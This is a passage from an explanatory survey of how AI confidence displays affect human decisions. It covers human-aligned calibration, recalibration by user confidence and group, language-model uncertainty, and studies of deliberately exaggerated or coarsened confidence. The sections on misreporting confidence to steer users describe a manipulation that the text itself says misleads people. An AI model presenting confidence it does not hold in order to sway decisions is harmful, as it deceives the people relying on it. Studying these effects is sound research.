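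The study had six groups of 45 people. Half of the participants found out after each question whether they had been right. Depending on the group, the model advised the participant, shared the decision (the more confident answer won), or decided alone while the participant watched.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the model's 80.4%. The table shows how many standard deviations the gap shrank compared with the first 40 questions.

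| Participants | While working with the model | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

The model's role made no significant difference, so even watching the model was enough to bring participants' confidence closer to its confidence. Their accuracy didn't change, and no gain in skill justified the shift. While working with the model, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the model. Matching its confidence more closely therefore widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

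The experiment had no group without a model, and every group saw the same average confidence. Most participants started below 80.4%, so anything that made people more confident with practice would also have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues counter that some people who started above 80.4% became less confident, but they accept that other causes may have contributed. The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* is better evidence that the displayed values matter, because it compared different displays of the same network's output.

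Drift in a person's confidence matters for recalibration because it moves cases from one level of h to another. Someone who answers "below $50,000" with 65% confidence has h = 0.35. If their confidence rises to 80%, h falls to 0.20, although the evidence is the same.

Suppose that, among patients with the same original b, the doctor has high confidence for 50, of whom 40 are ill, and middle confidence for 100, of whom 40 are ill. The correction table displays 0.80 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. After some months with the model, the doctor starts reporting high confidence for half of the middle group. The high group now has 100 patients, 60 of whom are ill, but the model still displays 0.80. If the doctor follows the model and treats patients above a threshold of 70%, 50 more patients are treated than before, although only 40% of them are ill.

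Alignment can also fail. For example, 75% of patients might be ill in another group, where the decision-maker has medium confidence and the model displays 0.75, while only 60% are ill in the group where the decision-maker has high confidence and the model displays 0.80. The illness rate is then lower in the group where both confidences are higher.

A developer can refit the table on recent cases, but a new table changes the numbers people see, which may shift their confidence again. None of the theorems shows that this process converges. Li and colleagues suggest giving people feedback on their own accuracy, which weakened the drift in their experiment. The amount of work people delegate may also matter. Cheatle and Banks (2026) report in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* that leaving cognitive work to AI impairs people's confidence calibration.

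The same experiment illustrates why a hospital should record h before displaying b. When the model acted as an adviser, participants' average confidence differed from the model's by 7.9 percentage points for their first answers, but by only 3.0 points for their final answers, which they gave after seeing the model's.

### Users whose confidence means different things

One correction table usually serves many people, and the same confidence h can go with higher accuracy in one person than in another. In the income experiment, participants' average confidence was only weakly correlated with their accuracy before they worked with the model (0.17), and the correlation was no longer significant afterwards.

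Gao et al. show that neither calibration nor human-alignment is enough to ensure equal utility for groups that differ in this way. In an invented example, specialists and trainees each see 100 patients for whom they report high confidence and the model displays 0.60. Of the specialists' patients, 80 are ill, compared with 40 of the trainees'. That is 120 of 200 overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated at this level of human confidence. With a threshold of 50%, both groups treat all their patients, which is the right decision for 80 of the specialists' patients but only 40 of the trainees'.

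The condition that Gao et al. add, inter-group-alignment, requires that the same pair of values mean nearly the same thing in both groups:

|P(Y = 1 | h, b, group 1) − P(Y = 1 | h, b, group 2)| ≤ α_g.

As in α-alignment, a developer may first set aside a fraction α_g/2 of the cases at each level of h. If the model is also human-aligned with tolerance α_h, the difference in expected utility between the groups is at most

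(G₀ + G₁) · [α_h/2 + (1 − α_h/2) · (3α_g − α_g²)].

This compares the groups at the same h and b, assuming that both make the same decisions. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then G₀ + G₁ = 2. With both tolerances at 0.05, the bound is 0.34, or 34 percentage points in the share of right decisions. With both at 0.01, it is 7 points. The bound is cautious, because if nothing is set aside and the true chances differ by at most 5 points, the shares of right decisions can also differ by at most 5 points when the decisions are the same.

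To meet both conditions, Gao et al. recalibrate the model separately for each combination of human confidence and user group. By the same reasoning as for Theorem 8, if the true chance in each group is within α/2 of the displayed value, the two chances are within α of each other. In the example, the specialists would see 0.80 and the trainees would see 0.40. The trainees would then stop treating and be right about 60 patients instead of 40.

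The specialists would still be right about 80. Inter-group alignment makes a given pair of confidence values mean the same thing for both groups, but it can't give trainees information that only specialists have, so a gap in overall accuracy may remain.

Gao et al. tested the method on the four tasks of Vodrahalli and colleagues, using 14,999 records from 469 people. They split participants by whether they had at least a master's degree. The table shows how much the true chances differed between the two groups at the same h and b.

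| Task | Average difference, original model | Average, recalibrated for h | Average, recalibrated for h and education | Largest difference, original model | Largest, recalibrated for h and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Cities | 0.109 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Sarcasm | 0.118 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Census | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.007 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

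Recalibrating for both h and education also gave the smallest difference in accuracy between the groups in all four tasks, without lowering overall utility. In Art, recalibrating for h alone made this difference larger than with the original model.

These results come from a simulation in which a small neural network turned each pair of values into a decision, so they don't show how people would respond to the new numbers. Education is also a rough stand-in for skill at dating a painting or recognising sarcasm. Splitting the users doubles the number of cells, even though each task has only about 32 different questions. In a hospital, the method would show different probabilities for the same patient depending on who is looking, which staff might find hard to accept.

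### More than two outcomes, and linked decisions

The theorems require a clear sense in which h and b both rise. With three possible diagnoses, raising the probability of one lowers that of at least one other, so the cells have no obvious order. The number of cells also grows quickly. In steps of 10%, there are 11 ways to divide the probability between two outcomes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and the doctor and the model must each choose one.

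*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes calibrating the full set of probabilities as very challenging. The common shortcut is to calibrate only the probability of the most likely outcome, but the paper notes that this assumes the user cares about that outcome. A doctor who reads "70% flu, 25% cold, 5% meningitis" may care mostly about the 5% chance of meningitis.

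A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has meningitis, and aligning the model for that question. This works if there are two options whose utilities depend only on the answer, but it doesn't extend easily to a choice among several treatments.

The theorems described here also don't cover linked decisions, because the theory treats each patient as one separate decision. A doctor who orders a test today and chooses a treatment tomorrow can't set the threshold for ordering the test without considering how they will use the result. Today's decision may also change the outcome that tomorrow's prediction is about.

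### Advice from language models

People increasingly get advice from language models, which fit the theory less well than risk scores do. A request may have no yes-or-no outcome. The user may also have no confidence h to report, because people often ask about things they don't know. Even when both exist, the user's decision depends on the answer's wording and reasoning as well as on the two confidence values.

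*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, all meant to help users make decisions. Of the 22 test sets that at least two of the methods used, 15 were multiple-choice. Only one intentionally included questions without a single right answer, although in medicine two patients with identical symptoms can have different diseases. None of the 22 involved decisions with serious consequences. Nineteen of the methods had to learn from data, and researchers had tested only 10 of those on data unlike the data they learned from.

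Devic and colleagues recommend adapting human-aligned calibration to language models. They also want experiments on whether people decide better with advice and a stated uncertainty than with advice alone or no advice. (They describe the 2023 theorem as showing that calibrated models are always suboptimal. It shows only that some are.)

It isn't clear what the stated uncertainty should measure. *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that popular definitions of uncertainty contradict each other and lose their meaning once a model converses with a user. It proposes research on models that ask follow-up questions and express uncertainty in words. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou find that widely used confidence estimates can appear well calibrated and still be incoherent as probabilities. For example, coherent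 probabilities for a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses "human-alignment" in a second sense, to mean the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's. The correlation was generally positive but weak to moderate, and training models to follow instructions weakened it. A high correlation would not imply the 2023 condition, and it could make the model less useful, because a model that is unsure about the same questions as its user can't help much with them.

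### Calibrated confidence that doesn't separate right from wrong

A model that is right 77% of the time and always reports 77% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. To help a person decide when to overrule the model, its confidence must also discriminate, meaning that it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC can measure this too, by comparing right answers with wrong ones instead of positive cases with negative ones. A value of 0.5 again means no better than chance.

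*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small language model, with 420 online participants on questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long texts and detecting deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers recalibrated the model's and the participants' confidence and used both to choose between the two answers. The best rules for choosing were right 69.3% of the time, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

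On 8.9% of the questions, the participants were right and the model was wrong, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given about 78% accuracy. The rules achieved almost none of this possible gain, partly because the model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes.

The problem was worst on 306 transcripts in which the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. It judged 76.8% of them correctly. Recalibration reduced the average calibration error from about 0.25 to about 0.05, but the AUC stayed near 0.50 for all 39 confidence measures the researchers tried. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best recalibrated measure had an AUC of 0.81.

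When a model reports 77% confidence in every answer, its confidence b that a case is suspicious takes only two values, 0.77 when it answers "suspicious" and 0.23 when it answers "not suspicious". The answer is still useful, but only the decision-maker's own confidence, h, can indicate that it is wrong in a particular case.

Seeing the model's reasoning did not clearly help people find its mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong.

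Recalibrating separately for each level of human confidence, h, can distinguish cases with the same model confidence, as it did in the 30-patient clinic. Xu and colleagues conclude that no later correction can improve a confidence value that doesn't discriminate, because it contains no signal to recalibrate, but that is true only of corrections that use the model's confidence alone.

For this to work on the transcripts, people would have to notice things that the model misses. There is some sign of this in one of the three deception datasets, where people tended to recognise social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. But the rules for choosing between unaided people and the model did no better than the model alone on any of the three datasets, and the study did not test recalibration by human confidence.

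## How alignment differs from deliberately misreporting confidence

A developer can also adjust only the displayed confidence, leaving the model's information unchanged, so that people respond to it better. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, 2022) found that people made better decisions when advice looked more certain than it really was. Their method is based on how people actually react to confidence values, rather than on what a monotone decision-maker could achieve with them, as in human-alignment theory.

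### Fitting the display to the user

The 2022 experiments used the four tasks already described (Art, Cities, Sarcasm and Census), and the advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers. It was fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 0.074. The method has four steps:

1. Record how people react to the advice. Here, 246 people in the United States gave 7,871 pairs of first and final answers.
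2. Fit a model of their behaviour. People changed their answers only about half the time, so one small neural network predicts whether a person will react at all, and another predicts how far they will move. The inputs include both confidence values, whether the two answers agree, and personal details such as age and education.
3. Find the display formula that leads to the best final answers according to this behaviour model. "Best" means the lowest log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes most.
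4. Show the adjusted advice to new people.

The formula works with the log-odds of b, A = ln(b/(1 − b)), which is positive when b is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. It replaces A by

sign(A) · (s·|A| + t)

and converts the result back to a probability. The number s controls how quickly the displayed confidence grows, and t sets a minimum for it. Neither can be negative, and with s = 1 and t = 0 nothing changes. With s = t = 1, values chosen here for illustration, 0.60 becomes 0.80, 0.90 becomes 0.96 and 0.40 becomes 0.20. The predicted label stays the same, but its displayed confidence is never below 73%. The fitted t was large, so even hesitant advice looked fairly sure.

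The behaviour model predicted a gain of 1.9 percentage points in final accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the adjusted advice. The adjusted advice improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer in nearly all tasks. The gains were larger in Art and Cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than in Sarcasm and Census, where it was right 78% of the time. Among British participants (50 per task), adjusted advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 points in Art and 1.7 points in Cities. With both countries combined, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

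Exaggerating confidence could help because people underused good advice. In the data behind the behaviour model, participants in the Art task were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing the advice, but they would have been right about 90% of the time if they had always followed it.

A further test with 100 people suggests that participants improved because they followed the advice more often, not because they got better at telling which advice to trust. One group saw the same high confidence on every Art question, so they couldn't use it to tell which answers were doubtful. Adjusted for differences in first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in this group, compared with 28.5 points with the fitted formula and 19.0 points with the original advice. Each group had only about 25 people, so these figures are rough.

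### An exaggeration passes the alignment test

As long as s is above zero, the 2022 formula is strictly increasing, so a higher b always gets a higher displayed value. Alignment depends only on order, so the adjusted advice has the same alignment errors as the original. Only the calibration requirement in human-aligned calibration rules out the adjusted advice.

The utility of the best monotone policy also stays the same. Nalisnick and colleagues present the 2023 theory as explaining why calibrated confidence had failed to help people in experiments like these. The theory shows that a calibrated model can limit the utility a monotone user achieves, but it can't explain why exaggerated values worked better, because the limit is the same for the original and the exaggerated values.

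The two approaches therefore address different losses. Alignment reduces the gap between the best monotone policy and the optimal policy. The 2022 method doesn't change that gap, but tries to bring people's actual decisions closer to the best they could make with the same information.

In the earlier example, the doctor with h = 0.3 sees 0.6, averages the two values and wrongly decides not to treat. With s = t = 1, the display shows 0.80 instead. The average is then 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5, so the doctor treats and is right for about 60 of every 100 such patients instead of 40.

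The same exaggeration does harm when a doctor believes the number and has a different threshold. In the first such table, with 1,000 patients and a treatment threshold of 10%, treating the 400 patients with b = 0.20 was worthwhile. The exaggerated display shows 0.08 for these patients, so a doctor who trusts it leaves them untreated, and the total benefit falls from 1,600 to 1,200. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a developer could choose s and t with a different loss function when some mistakes are especially harmful. But the developer might then need a separate display for each threshold, whereas doctors with different thresholds can all use the same calibrated number.

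They also describe an idealised version that uses the person's first answer. Suppose someone follows advice only if the model's confidence exceeds their own by at least 10 points. The best strategy is then to raise the displayed confidence just enough to persuade them, unless the advice is too uncertain to be worth following. Recalibrating for each level of h also shows different numbers to people with different opinions, but those numbers are accurate for that level of h, whereas these are chosen to influence the decision. Because the adjustment varies with h, it can change how cases compare across levels of h, so it may not preserve alignment.

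### When exaggeration backfires

Nizri and colleagues tested another deliberate distortion in their rain and loan experiments. Prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks, holds that they treat high probabilities as lower than stated and low ones as higher. Under the researchers' formula, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so their correction displays a 79% chance as 90% or slightly more. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely with this correction than with calibration alone, though, as before, this doesn't show that the decisions were better.

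Another experiment found that an AI's overconfidence made people's decisions worse. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average displayed confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
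|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence made people adopt more advice, as in the 2022 experiments, but here too much of the additional advice was wrong. The accuracy of the advice may explain the different outcomes. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerating confidence raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but by only 0.7 points when it was right 75%. Little benefit might remain at 70%.

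*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and could revise their answers after seeing a suggestion with high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" confidence but by only 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" confidence. The researchers see this as a warning against deliberately distorting confidence.

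However, the study did not test the kind of distortion used in 2022. It called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. In the usual sense, calibration is a property of a set of cases, not of a single suggestion. High confidence always meant a right answer in the eight "calibrated" puzzles and a wrong answer in the seven "miscalibrated" ones. An exaggeration that preserves the order of confidence values can't produce this reversal. The result shows how much people suffer when the order is wrong, which supports the concern behind alignment more than it counts against exaggeration. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have affected the comparison.

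### What happens when users learn about the distortion

Users can discover an exaggeration by seeing outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using only its displayed confidence. After every round, they found out whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time, and each of four groups saw a different kind of confidence.

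| Displayed confidence | Right judgments, first 10 rounds | Right judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 rounds to correct for displayed confidence that was too high or too low. An exaggerated display should therefore lose much of its effect, good or bad, on users who get regular feedback. The 2022 experiments could not show this because participants received no feedback on individual questions, and Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated people's behaviour as fixed.

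The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants did not reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. This supports the theory's focus on order, since users can relearn what a number means more easily than they can accept that a higher number is worse. But more than half the group learned the reversal, so at least some people can abandon a monotone rule. The task was simpler than the doctor's problem, because participants had no useful information of their own and needed only one rule for all cases.

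Telling people about a distortion may work less well than letting them learn it. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, compared with just over a quarter in the first experiment. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more good advice, so their final results were no better. Because participants received both the explanation and the feedback, it is impossible to tell which lowered trust.

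### The two approaches compared

| | Human-aligned calibration | Display fitted to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What it improves | The best result a monotone user could reach | The final answers that a behaviour model predicts |
| Data needed | h, b and the outcome for the same cases | First and final answers, displayed advice and outcomes |
| Assumed user | Monotone, with enough experience to find a good policy | Biased in a stable way that the behaviour model captures |
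| Is the number true given h? | Yes, within a tolerance, if the developer recalibrates for each level of h; otherwise only on average | No, and not on average either |
| If users learn how it was made | They can follow a recalibrated number directly | They can undo the exaggeration, which removes its effect |

For alignment, a developer can collect h before anyone has seen the model's confidence, then use those records to correct the model's confidence. To fit a deliberately misreported display, the developer has to observe people reacting to displayed advice, and must repeat this if their reactions change. However, the 2022 formula has only two numbers to fit and doesn't need h when the system is in use, while recalibration may need a table of 30 values and an opinion from the doctor before the model can display anything.

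Misreporting can't help a user who shares the developer's goals, decides from b alone and responds to it correctly, because a calibrated b already leads that user to the best decision. It becomes useful to a developer when users are biased or when the developer wants something else. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) analyses a setting where the designer of the predictions and their user may have different goals. The user trusts each prediction and acts on it, so the designer chooses predictions that best serve the designer's own goals, within a fixed limit on calibration error. The mathematics of choosing a display for its effect is therefore the same whether or not that effect benefits the user. Exaggeration also misleads users, which Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge when they advise against using their method in practice, and people who discover it may stop trusting the model.

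### Fewer categories, all of them true

A developer can strengthen people's response to a model without displaying anything false. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing the exact probability with a few categories, such as "above 50%" and "below 50%", and choosing the boundaries to suit how people use the information.

Suppose a model gives values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 equally often among the patients above 50%, and these are the true probabilities of illness whatever the doctor thinks. On average, 75% of these patients are ill. A doctor with h = 0.3 who averages the two opinions gets 0.425 for a patient with b = 0.55 and wrongly leaves that patient untreated. If the display shows only "above 50%" and the doctor takes this to mean 0.75, the average is 0.525 and the doctor treats the patient. The message is true, but for this patient it has the same effect as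 exaggerating the model's confidence.

The opposite can happen to the clearest cases. A doctor with h = 0.2 would treat a patient with b = 0.95, because the average of the two is 0.575. If the doctor knows only that the patient belongs to a category with an average b of 0.75, the result is 0.475 and the doctor does not treat the patient.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the person's own opinion about a case, the best display has two categories, under mild assumptions about how the person forms beliefs. When the person's beliefs depart from Bayes' rule, this two-category display gives better results on average than the exact probability. If the designer doesn't know the person's opinion, a good approximation is usually to place the boundary where someone using only the model would change their decision, which for a doctor is the treatment threshold c.

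An experiment tested this with 149 loan specialists, who each judged 50 real loan applications in five conditions. Correct approvals and correct denials were worth the same, so the recommended boundary under the theory was 50%.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
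| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The 50% boundary also saved about three seconds per application compared with the exact probability. But specialists would have been right 82% of the time if they had just followed the AI, because their own opinions added no information to its score. So in this experiment, as in the one in 2022, anything that made people rely more on the model improved their results.

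When the person has their own information, coarsening can remove detail they need. A confident doctor whose best cut-off is 0.3 can't tell from a display that shows only "below 50%" whether b is 0.4 or 0.1. Coarsening also merges values, as rounding does, so a developer who coarsens an aligned model should check alignment again afterwards.

The evidence so far is mixed. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that coarsening had no advantage over exact predictions when online participants checked facts. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, proves that coarsening can sometimes correct a biased user without losing any of the information's value. But this kind of bias is hardest to correct in the problems where information is most valuable.

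### Teaching a person to judge alone

Exaggerating or coarsening a model's confidence is meant to improve decisions people make while they have the model. The preregistered blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* aimed instead to improve people's judgment after the model is gone. It tested three confidence displays, with 100 novices each, and the most helpful one was underconfident.

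The recalibrated display stretched the network's log-odds while keeping 50% fixed. This kept the values in the same order, apart from rounding to whole percentages, so the two displays differed only in calibration. The mean squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.036 for the original display and 0.005 for the recalibrated one.

On the same measure, the novices who practised with the original display improved from 0.063 to 0.041. The differences between the groups' gains in accuracy could have been due to chance.

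This is probably because the appropriate level of certainty depends on who is judging. A network that is right 94% of the time should usually be almost sure, but a novice who is right 70% of the time and copies that certainty will be overconfident by about 24 points. The original display showed less confidence than the network's accuracy justified, but that level was closer to what a novice's accuracy justified. Participants appear to have learned only this general level of caution, since the researchers found no sign that they had learned which cells deserved more doubt.

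Teaching and assisting can therefore require opposite adjustments to the same model. If a developer uses a 94% accurate network to assist a novice, the novice should follow it, and showing more confidence may help. If the developer uses it to teach the novice, the network should demonstrate how confident a less accurate judge ought to be, so it may need to show less. The experiment tested only teaching, since participants never revised a judgment after seeing the network's.

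### When each approach has the advantage

The 30-patient clinic example shows that recalibration can achieve something exaggeration cannot. The table gives the number of correct decisions for a doctor who averages the two confidence values and for the best monotone policy. The exaggerated display again uses s = t = 1.

| Display | Doctor who averages | Best monotone policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 14 | 26 |
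| Exaggerated values | 20 | 26 |
| Values recalibrated for each h | 30 | 30 |

Exaggeration helps the averaging doctor by making the model's confidence dominate the average, which gives the same 20 right decisions as using the model alone. It can't help any monotone doctor make more than 26 right decisions, because it still displays one value for two groups of patients who need different decisions. Recalibration separates these groups, and the corrected values of 0 and 1 are extreme enough to determine the decision even after averaging.

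When h adds nothing to b, the advantage can reverse. A calibrated model is then already correct at every level of h, so recalibration doesn't change its values. If users still give their own opinions too much weight, exaggerating the model's confidence can bring them closer to the right decisions. This is most likely to help people who use an accurate model only briefly, get no feedback and face equal costs for both kinds of error, as in the 2022 experiments. Conditions are nearly the opposite for a hospital doctor who uses the model every day, has private information and treats different patients at different thresholds.

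A developer could also combine the two by recalibrating for each h and then applying the same exaggeration at every level. This would preserve the order that recalibration created, but the numbers would no longer be accurate. Telling a doctor who averages the model's confidence with their own to follow the recalibrated number instead might achieve the same thing without the distortion. No published experiment appears to have compared these options on the same task.

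A developer can also use knowledge of people's behaviour when training the model. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assume that people keep their own answer when they are confident enough and otherwise accept the model's recommendation. They therefore weight each training case by the chance that a person would accept advice on it. In their experiment, people made significantly more accurate decisions with this model than with a conventionally trained one, mainly on cases where they were unsure. The model becomes more accurate where people will use it, so the developer doesn't have to change how confident it looks.
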